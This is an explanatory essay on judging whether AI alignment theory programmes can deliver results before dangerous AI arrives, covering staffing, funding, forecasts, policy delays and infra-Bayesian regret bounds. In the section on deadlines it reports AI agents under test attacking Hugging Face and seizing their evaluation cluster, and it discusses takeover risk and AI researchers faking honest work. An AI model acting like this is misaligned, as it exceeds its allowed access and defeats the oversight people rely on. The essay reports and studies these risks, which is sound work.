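# How to estimate whether alignment theory is advancing fast enough

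## The research programmes and the question of pace

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of this work is testing current models and fixing what goes wrong. Alignment theory is the search for general results, usually mathematical ones, about agents, concepts or learning that would also apply to systems nobody has built yet. Some researchers in this small field think artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within a few years, so they have to ask whether a theory can be ready by then.

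### Why some researchers want a theory

A model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. The inputs may change, an attacker may write a worst-case prompt, the reward may have measured the wrong thing, or human oversight may fail. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats all of these as failures of learning. Testers can only check situations they can set up, and they can't set up the large, long-running, real-world tasks that matter most for a very capable system. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers launched in 2026, wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to those tasks.

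Vanessa Kosoy, who leads one of the programmes described below, makes the case for mathematics in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy argues that experiments alone can't show how a result extends to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. With a theory, researchers could build a model of the situation and prove, within that model, that a given AI design is aligned. Kosoy compares the limits of such a proof to those of cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. But people could then check a list of stated assumptions instead of a chain of rough steps, each of which might hide an error. Kosoy also expects a theory to help people who never use it for calculations, just as understanding heat and entropy helps an engineer reason about engines. Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy for a general audience, similarly argues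 that everyday words such as "goals" and "understanding" let everyone join the discussion but are so vague that they make the questions intractable.

In *The Plan* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue from the history of engineering that engineering usually works well where people already understand the foundations, and that trial and error does poorly until theory has narrowed the search. Deep learning is a difficult case for this argument because engineers got it to work without a finished theory. Wentworth's explanation in an earlier edition, *The Plan* (2023), is that brute-force training let networks learn good concepts on their own but left those concepts hidden from people. If that is right, success at building capable systems doesn't show that trial and error will also make them safe.

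None of this shows that the existing programmes will deliver what the argument requires. Resolution's founders, who favour theory, aim for guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training, and do not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks. They also note that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier.

### Three programmes

Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an outside survey of AI safety research, lists nine theoretical agendas, including the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions. Singular learning theory comes from statistics and has its own following.

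Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) in 2018. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. The work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run, and tries to repair its defects. The finished theory would yield a protocol for training an AI to learn a user's values and act on them, with a proof that it works under clear assumptions. The current candidate for this protocol is called Physicalist Superimitation. People often confuse the whole agenda with infra-Bayesianism, the part in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application by Kosoy, lists three main focus areas for Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory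 (CORAL). It connects only one of them, the study of several agents interacting, with infra-Bayesianism.

Wentworth works with Lorell on his natural abstractions programme, which had been his main focus for a few years by the end of 2023. The conjecture is that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. In a box of gas, for example, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules so fast that soon only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the volume, help to predict anything. A human and a superintelligence would both end up describing the gas by those quantities. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when this convergence happens in general and how to recognise such concepts inside an AI. Their main mathematical tool so far is called natural latents. If they succeed, people could look through an AI's own concepts for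 a good aim and redirect its planning towards it, a step Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of how the geometry of a model's loss landscape relates to what the model learns. The landscape is the model's error at every possible setting of its internal numbers. Timaeus, an organisation that began in October 2023, has done most to apply the theory to alignment. At launch it named Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, as research director, and he later left a tenured post for the work. According to Timaeus (2025), training data shapes the landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training determines which algorithms the finished model runs. The team tracks this process with measurements such as the learning coefficient, a gauge of a model's complexity. It hopes to read a model's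 inner workings from the landscape and to steer what a model learns by choosing the data.

The programmes partly depend on one another. Wentworth and Lorell think that SLT, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation for one half of their project, and Kosoy hopes that part of the LTA will explain why deep learning generalises. Success in one programme could therefore shorten the work in another, and a flaw in a shared assumption could slow more than one.

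### Staff and money

For most of their history these have been very small operations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has helped fund all three, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the amounts evaluators recommended for a year of that funding. Timaeus also had a larger backer, Open Philanthropy, whose *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* records a grant of $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses.

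Timaeus's people became part of a larger effort in 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June they joined researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a nonprofit named Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research, and Murfet is one of the founders. Later that year, Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

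| Group | People | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL (LTA) | 2: Kosoy and Alex Appel | About $400,000 spent in a year | Kosoy |
| Wentworth and Lorell (natural abstractions) | 2 | $258,000 and $230,000, from one funder's 2025 round | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Timaeus (SLT), at its start in 2023 | 4 | $145,000 | Timaeus |
| Timaeus, early 2025 | 8, with up to 12 expected soon | About $2.5 million for 2025 | Timaeus |
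| Resolution, 2026 | 40 to 80 planned within two years | $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs | Resolution |

Even without the conditional part, Resolution's grant is 270 times what CORAL spent in a year. Only part of it will go to SLT, because Resolution also plans to work on several other subjects, including game theory and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do). Kosoy's application for about a year's pay and costs for a third CORAL researcher raised nothing. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the subject has between one and ten full-time staff, including people outside Wentworth's pair.

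The pace is hard to judge when so few people work on a programme. If one of two researchers leaves, the programme loses half its staff. The past output of two people is also weak evidence of what a team of twenty would do with the same problems.

### MIRI's path from research to policy

Much of alignment theory began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is now the best-known source of doubt that the theory will be ready in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

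According to MIRI (2024), from about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 its main research became agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that studies what an agent is, ideal or real. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

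Soares was writing about the projects of 2017, so his statement is poor evidence about agent foundations, which MIRI kept supporting at a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022, and even weaker evidence about the LTA or natural abstractions. MIRI's judgement of the whole field came later. In 2023 it reordered its work around policy, public communication and research, and in the 2024 update it expected the first two to take priority. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a member of the staff, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term.

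In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen has since announced a group of five, with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, that will continue agent foundations work in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Gillen expects that work to be of little use if ASI comes soon, and generally ranks efforts to delay the race above technical safety research. So some of the people doing the theory are also pessimists about timing. The two groups are linked by funding too. MIRI has given grants to Kosoy, and Soares was one of the evaluators in the 2025 round that recommended funds for CORAL, Wentworth, Lorell and Timaeus.

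### Solvable, and solvable in time

Someone who says that alignment theory "won't work" could mean that the problem has no solution of the kind the programme is looking for. Or they could mean that a solution exists and will come too late. A simple product keeps the two claims apart:

P(in time) = P(solvable) × P(in time, given solvable)

Suppose one observer gives a programme a 90% chance of being able to solve its problem at all, and a 10% chance of doing so before the deadline if it can. A second observer reverses the numbers. Both arrive at a 9% chance of success in time, but the first has more reason to want a delay. If governments gave the field another twenty years, the first observer might raise the conditional chance from 10% to 60%, and the overall figure would go from 9% to 54%. The second observer's overall figure could never pass 10%, however long the delay.

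Kosoy draws this distinction about the LTA, and is "fairly optimistic" that it leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time. Kosoy reports that the work has hit no obstacle that casts doubt on the whole endeavour, which bears on whether the problem is solvable, and that most of the work still lies ahead, which bears on how long a solution will take. The lack of obstacles is therefore not a sign that the LTA is on schedule, nor is slow progress a sign that it can't succeed.

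MIRI's official position is also mainly about time. It proposes a halt until humanity understands the problem far better, which makes little sense unless better understanding is possible. In the discussion under the 2024 update, a participant who answered for MIRI said the premise is that nobody will solve alignment in time, and that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without it. Soares and Yudkowsky also think people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

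Another commenter there thought the field could solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. This person estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. If alignment is like that, little progress so far is weak evidence about either factor in the product. But the example doesn't show when a breakthrough would come, and it comes from a problem that someone did eventually solve.

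### The steps of an estimate

To judge whether a programme will finish in time, an estimator has to answer several questions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier answers.

1. Choose the finish line, the result a programme must deliver to count as having succeeded. A theorem about idealised agents and a training method that an AI company can use are very different distances away.
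2. Choose the deadline, the date after which a result would come too late to affect the first AI able to cause a global catastrophe.
3. Measure progress so far. Nobody can observe the distance to the finish line, so the estimator needs a progress proxy, something countable to use in its place. The LTA has a published list of subproblems, and one can count how many its researchers have solved. Timaeus announces milestones in advance, and one can check whether it met them. Wentworth reports on the state of natural abstractions at the end of most years, and one can compare the reports.
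4. Ask whether more researchers would shorten the work. Some steps can't begin until others end, and a chain of such steps takes a certain number of calendar years however many people join. That is its serial time.
5. Allow for help from AI. Together with extra staff and better methods, it gives a speed-up factor, the number by which to multiply the programme's current pace.
6. Combine all of this into a chance of finishing before the deadline, with the uncertainty in each input carried through to the answer.
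7. Compare the answer with the views of people who know the record well, at MIRI and inside the programmes, and find out which of the earlier steps they disagree about.

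## Setting the finish line and the deadline

Whether a research programme is advancing fast enough depends on what it is meant to achieve and by when. Two observers could agree about every theorem the LTA has produced since 2018 and still disagree about whether it is on schedule, if one is waiting for a way to train a safe AI and the other for a better set of concepts, or if one expects dangerous AI in 2029 and the other in 2050. An estimator should choose both the goal and the deadline before looking at the record, because leaving either open would let them reach whatever verdict they like.

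### What each programme would have to deliver

The LTA's finish line is its theory of agents plus a training protocol that is provably safe under stated assumptions. The candidate protocol, Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA), is still a hypothesis, but the list of problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows what a working version would need.

AIXI, the idealised agent from which the LTA starts, describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations. Kosoy points out that scientists instead look for simple equations about particles or fields, and that the same physics would be horribly complicated if written as equations for the colours on a person's retina. An AI that serves someone else needs hypotheses about a physical world that contains both it and its user. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the branch of the LTA that deals with such hypotheses, is the basis of Physicalist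 Superimitation. The AI then has to recognise its user as an agent, infer what the user values, and plan for those values even when they concern things it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria.

Inferring values is difficult because any behaviour looks perfect under some set of values, so even a person who walks into a lamp post might have wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued on these grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, but Kosoy disagrees. The proof also has to establish how much the AI must observe before it has learned the values, because a guarantee that takes effect after a million years is useless. And it has to apply to an AI that real computers can run, in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. The usual guarantees for trial-and-error learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

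Even with a complete proof, people would have to check that its assumptions hold for the AI they build, which might take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. The AI also has to be powerful. As Kosoy told Petillo, a program that does nothing isn't dangerous, but it doesn't protect anyone from dangerous AI that others build.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023 edition) describes a finish line for work on natural abstractions. Researchers would understand agency and abstraction well enough to read what goes on inside a model, using methods that keep working in situations they hadn't tested. They would then retarget the AI's search towards a good aim found among its concepts. Current methods fall short. ROME, for example, looks for a pattern in a network's internal numbers that seems to match a human concept and then edits it, but the patterns turn out to mix several concepts.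 Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers pick units that are easy to measure, such as single neurons, instead of discovering the units the network really uses. Researchers also need a precise description, ideally a mathematical one, of the human concept they are trying to match.

The translation doesn't have to be exact. Let U measure what people want and V the aim that the AI pursues, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the outcome that scores best on V, and y is the outcome that is really best, then

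U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

So people lose at most 2ε when the AI pursues V. The ε bound is hard to guarantee because it has to hold in every situation the AI could bring about. Wentworth gives the example of engineers who worry that a device leaks secrets by radio. Ensuring that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets isn't enough, because a clever adversary can still recover them with more complicated statistics. No adversary can recover them if the signal and the secrets have zero mutual information. Natural abstractions would have to supply equally robust definitions of the concepts people care about.

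Timaeus's stated hopes for SLT imply a finish line of tools that predict and steer what training produces. To be useful for safety, the tools would have to predict traits such as whether a model behaves honestly when nobody is checking, and do so for the largest models. Developers would still need to know what to steer towards, and that may have to come from another research programme.

### Weaker finish lines

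A programme that falls short of all this could still help. It might give researchers elsewhere better concepts, as Kosoy hopes the LTA will. It might produce a partial tool, such as a measurement developers could use to detect worrying changes in a model during training. Or it might give people enough understanding to direct AI systems that do alignment research and to check their output.

The last of these could make an enormous difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. He said a few years might be enough with a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. But this assumes that the AI researchers are aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*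 (2026) describes a bootstrapping problem in which people have to get honest work out of AI researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Even this weaker finish line therefore requires people to tell good alignment research from a convincing fake.

Suppose a programme will produce useful concepts in two years, a partial tool in eight and a proven protocol in twenty-five. If dangerous AI is ten years away, the concepts and the tool will arrive in time, but the protocol won't. If it is five years away, only the concepts will arrive in time. An optimist and a pessimist who agree on the programme's record could therefore both be right about whether it is advancing fast enough, if they are judging it against different finish lines or deadlines.

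Accepting weaker finish lines lets a programme's supporters keep lowering them until the programme has crossed one. An estimator can guard against this by fixing the line in advance and naming who would use the result and what they would do differently. Almost any mathematical paper gives somebody a new concept, so "better concepts" could be defined to mean, for example, that a team outside the programme has used one of its concepts to change how an AI company trains its most advanced models. This test is much harder, and Resolution's founders have conceded that no theory nonprofit has had that kind of effect.

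The value of a weaker finish line also depends on the programme. Kosoy argues that if people don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI they design without it will probably be too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it will probably be unaligned. On this argument, completing three quarters of the LTA would provide far less than three quarters of its value. Wentworth looks for problems that many alignment plans would run into, so that an answer stays useful when the plan changes. This makes partial success a more credible aim for natural abstractions than for the LTA.

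### What current forecasts put a date on

Published forecasts for very advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but forecasters are also predicting different events.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail. In lectures in Toronto in November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover here means, for example, that AI has overpowered governments and makes decisions humans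 used to make. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives the percentages Christiano assigned in September to a catastrophic loss of control. He has no mathematical model behind such figures and calls them subjective opinion.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an event it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over three months, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each moved their median forecast about a year and a half earlier. Brendan Halstead added a forecast in August. Kokotajlo and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also give dates for the full automation of AI research and development. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, gave a rough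 date for superintelligence in an interview with Reed (2026).

The latest date in the table below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

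| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Infobae |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
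| Kokotajlo, July | Full automation of AI research and development | Median end of 2028 | Rodriguez and Cox |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research |
| Irving, June | Superintelligence | Roughly two to three years away | Reed |
| Experts, April to May | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
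| Superforecasters, April to May | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Kokotajlo and Redwood Research disagree, because they give different chances for the same event by the same date. The gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the experts' 2050 is harder to interpret, partly because the experts' date assumes the event happens before 2100. Their median estimate of the chance of that is 80%, so their unconditional chance is only about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

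The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey, all three groups, including the public, forecast a benchmark result for the end of 2026: the length of the software tasks that some AI would complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their medians were three to four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. One benchmark can't settle a forecast about every office job, but the answers also predate AI's advances in mathematics in October, which Christiano thinks exceeded those of the previous decade. After those advances, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier.

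### From forecasts to a deadline

The event that matters for alignment theory is the arrival of the first AI able to cause a global catastrophe, and none of these events matches it exactly. Economic milestones are a particularly poor substitute, because a dangerous AI might never go on sale. It might cost far more than the workers it could replace, or write excellent malware but be hopeless at some ordinary office job. An AI also doesn't have to beat professionals at everything to do damage. In one incident this year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform of another company, Hugging Face, and took over the cluster that was running their evaluation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could create lasting networks of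 hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The Automated Coder, by contrast, could arrive before AI is dangerous, because writing software is only one of the skills a takeover would need. Forecasters who use it as a deadline have to add an estimate of how long AI would then take to acquire the other skills.

Christiano's figures are about the disaster, and a dangerous AI could exist for some time without causing one. The chance that such an AI exists within three years must therefore be higher than the chance of a catastrophe:

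P(dangerous AI exists) = P(catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe, given that dangerous AI exists)

If a catastrophe occurred within the three years in half of the cases where a dangerous AI was built in that time, Christiano's 15% would imply a 30% chance that such an AI exists by then. The deadline for theory is earlier, because developers need the result before they train the system. Turning a theorem into a new kind of AI might take years, while a measurement tool might be ready to use within weeks.

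The deadline has to be a probability distribution, whichever event the estimator chooses. If the deadline were simply Halstead's median date for the Automated Coder, which falls before 2030, a programme due to finish at the end of 2034 would look hopelessly late. But Halstead gives a 20% chance that the event won't have happened by then. A median can also make a programme look safer than it is. Against the experts' median of 2050, a programme that finishes in 2039 looks eleven years early, but their forecast gives about a 20% chance that it will be too late. An estimator who takes both kinds of forecaster seriously would do better to convert both forecasts to the same event, give each a weight and average the probabilities year by year than to split the difference between the medians. The averaged probabilities can then go into the calculation that combines the deadline with a programme's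 pace.

Alignment theorists don't agree on a deadline either. Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably multiple decades away, and that expecting AGI within ten years was "a little extreme". Wentworth plans for two scenarios instead of one date. A pace comfortably fast enough for Kosoy's estimate would be far too slow for Irving's.

### How much time policy could add

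Governments and companies can move the deadline. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who uses them should add the effect of a slowdown. Christiano already expects the world to go slower than it could, so adding a slowdown to that forecast would count some of the same months twice.

The largest detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, roughly a decade later than it forecasts. Under this proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would agree to inspect each other's data centres and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.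 The pause could continue past 2040 if nobody had solved alignment by then.

The project's researchers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If it added ten years, the expected gain would be six months to two years. But Plan A most likely won't happen and so would add no time, so it is better to estimate the two cases separately than to use the average. The added years would also help some research more than others. Human theorists would get ten more years of calendar time, but from the mid-2030s they would be working alongside AI systems as able as they are.

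Amodei's proposals of 30 November would add much less. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use each powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). If four generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous one, the waits would add eight to twelve months at most, and less if companies do other work in the meantime. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of this length would need four to six generations to add one year.

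The other proposals would let the government block unsafe models and make companies meet safety thresholds before going further. These could add more delay, but nobody can say in advance how many months. The commentator Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the whole list as a minimum. Amodei also thinks a year of experiments on today's models could teach developers a lot about how to build AI well. A theory that needs another twenty years would gain much less from the same delay.

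Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it has postponed the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects will continue and make up some of the lost time. It has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either commitment, because only Anthropic knew the original schedule. Even if Anthropic keeps both, the deadline may hardly move, because other companies have made no such promise.

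An international halt, which MIRI supports, has no fixed length. Astral Codex Ten's discussion of Plan A is the best guide to how long one might last, and it gives several reasons to use the time within a decade or two. Treaties break down. Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty over Ukraine in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips could probably reach dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, the hardware needed to train a dangerous system shrinks until inspectors can no longer find it. A halt might last longer if it also stopped those improvements, but Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping them could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

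A ban in one country would add far less time. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. The AI Futures Project's August update puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, so China might reach the same point only about seven months later. The delay would be longer if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

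## Counting solved subproblems: the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy published a list of the LTA's problems in April 2023. An estimator can compare it with what researchers have proved in the three and a half years since and calculate the fraction of problems solved.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five problems with AIXI. Kosoy splits one of them into three parts, and counting those parts separately gives seven items.

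### The seven subproblems

1. Computational limits. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, which no real machine can do. Efficient learning methods exist for worlds with a small number of states, but such worlds are too simple to describe reality. Kosoy wants something in between: a rich set of hypotheses, ranked by simplicity, for which an agent can find good plans in a reasonable time.
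2. Traps. A trap is a situation the agent can't get out of. Suppose that button A leads to permanent success in one possible world and permanent failure in another, while button B does the reverse. An agent can't find out which world it is in without risking everything, so no guarantee of successful learning can cover both.
3. Password-guessing games. An agent that has to guess a 40-digit binary password faces more than a trillion possibilities, although it takes only those 40 digits and a few rules to describe the game. Kosoy would like a guarantee that agents learn simple worlds quickly, and this world is simple but very slow to learn.
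4. Nonrealizability. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A real agent is much smaller than its world and can't hold an exact model of it. Agents that model each other have the same difficulty, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.
5. Value ontology. AIXI's goals concern only what it observes. To make it pursue goals about things it can't see, one could have it aim for its best estimate of them. But that estimate is an average over many possible universes, and a guarantee about it needn't hold in the universe where the agent actually lives.
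6. Cartesian privilege. AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a simple account of its own observations, as if it had a special place in the universe. This can lead to strange beliefs, such as that somebody is simulating the world from its point of view.
7. Descriptive agent theory. A theory of ideal agents doesn't tell people which real systems are agents or what those systems want. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have a measure of intelligence, but it takes the system's goal as given and depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of computing language. Kosoy's alternative looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that explain a system's behaviour without being contrived.

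### Planning with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is the LTA's main approach to nonrealizability. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy traces its central idea to imprecise probability, a theory that had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. If none of the hypotheses is true, the usual guarantees about the agent's performance no longer apply. Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that infra-Bayesianism is meant for this case, where the agent doesn't or can't consider the true environment possible when it starts to learn.

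An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It excludes some probabilities and leaves the others open. Take a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and an agent with no opinion about where. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the value of a bet f, given a set Ψ of probability distributions, as its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution μ in the set:

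E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in Ψ.

A bet that pays 1 on heads is therefore worth 0.4 to the agent, because the chance of heads might be as low as 0.4. The same bet on tails is worth 0.3, because the chance of heads might be as high as 0.7. If someone offers a certain 0.45 instead, the agent takes it, whereas a Bayesian who settles on the middle of the range, 0.55, bets on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent also has more reason to hedge, because splitting its stake evenly between heads and tails gets it exactly 0.5 whatever the coin does. The Bayesian would still rather put everything on heads.

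Suppose the chance of heads changes from flip to flip, in a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all describe coins with a fixed bias has no true hypothesis, but the infra-Bayesian hypothesis that the chance always lies between 0.4 and 0.7 can still be true. An infra-Bayesian agent can start with many hypotheses of this kind, drop those that the evidence contradicts and rely on the rest, so it can learn something true about the world without a complete model.

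One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. For the people around it, the designer can only give a set of probabilities, partly because people may react unpredictably to what the robot did earlier.

If the agent has learned that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, the worst case it plans for is a one-in-a-million chance, so planning for the worst case doesn't mean always expecting a disaster.

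### What a regret bound promises

Regret is what an agent loses because it has to learn. It is the gap between what the agent could have counted on if it had known the true hypothesis from the start and what it actually earns. A regret bound is a proven limit on that gap. Appel and Kosoy define it for a hypothesis M and T rounds of play as

Regret = max [T × V(M) − expected total reward], over all environments consistent with M.

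V(M) is the best average reward per round that an agent could guarantee itself if M were all it knew. For the coin, without the split bet, V(M) is 0.45, so an agent that knew M could guarantee itself a total reward of 4,500 over 10,000 rounds. If a learning agent can expect only 4,400 in the least favourable environment, its regret is the difference, 100.

Whether the agent improves depends on how fast regret grows with T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing as much per round as it did at the start. If it grows with the square root of T, then 100 times as many rounds produce only ten times as much regret, and the average loss per round falls to a tenth. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps regret within a constant multiple of T^p for some p below 1.

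This standard is lenient because it compares the agent with what M guarantees, not with the best action in hindsight, which might have earned much more. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason to use it, since earlier researchers had proved that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. But under this standard, an agent with low regret may still miss opportunities that none of its hypotheses describe.

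### What researchers have proved since 2023

The first major result on nonrealizability concerned bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the payoff. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved a regret bound that grows roughly with the square root of T. The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about expected values. Kosoy says that one of the assumptions is there only because it makes the bound much easier to derive, and that hypotheses in the form of inequalities often have poor bounds. The theorem doesn't cover even the simple coin above, because the range from 0.4 to 0.7 is a pair of inequalities.

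Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper has a much wider scope. They extended a theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary probabilities into infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. A good action should either earn close to the best possible reward or help the agent find out which hypothesis is true. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to forgo per round while its actions reveal little about which hypothesis is true.

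Their algorithm alternates between forecasting and acting. The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis bets on what will happen next. One extra bettor makes money whenever the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards, which keeps them from staying that way. The agent then chooses its actions so that it can't lose much under any hypothesis that roughly fits the forecast. Appel and Kosoy prove that

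Regret ≤ 2T × d + a + 2Tδ,

where d is the coefficient, a limits the total over-optimism of the forecasts, and δ is a small allowance for the chance that the forecasting guarantees fail.

They can also say which problems are learnable. If d shrinks quickly enough as the forecasts improve, and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than T, the agent learns. If d shrinks more slowly than any power of the forecasting error, no algorithm can learn the problem, as they define learning. The theory gives less precise limits on how fast an agent can learn. In one of their examples, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

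For the linear bandits of 2024, the theory reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. With 100 dimensions, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100. Appel and Kosoy also improved a bound for worlds with finitely many states where play restarts after each episode. That bound now grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), where T now counts episodes, but it grows faster with the number of states than the old one did. For a world with ten states and two actions, and rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

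Both results leave out important parts of the problem. The finite-state result doesn't deal with traps, because each episode starts afresh and a mistake can't ruin all the later ones. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient either, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same growth in T.

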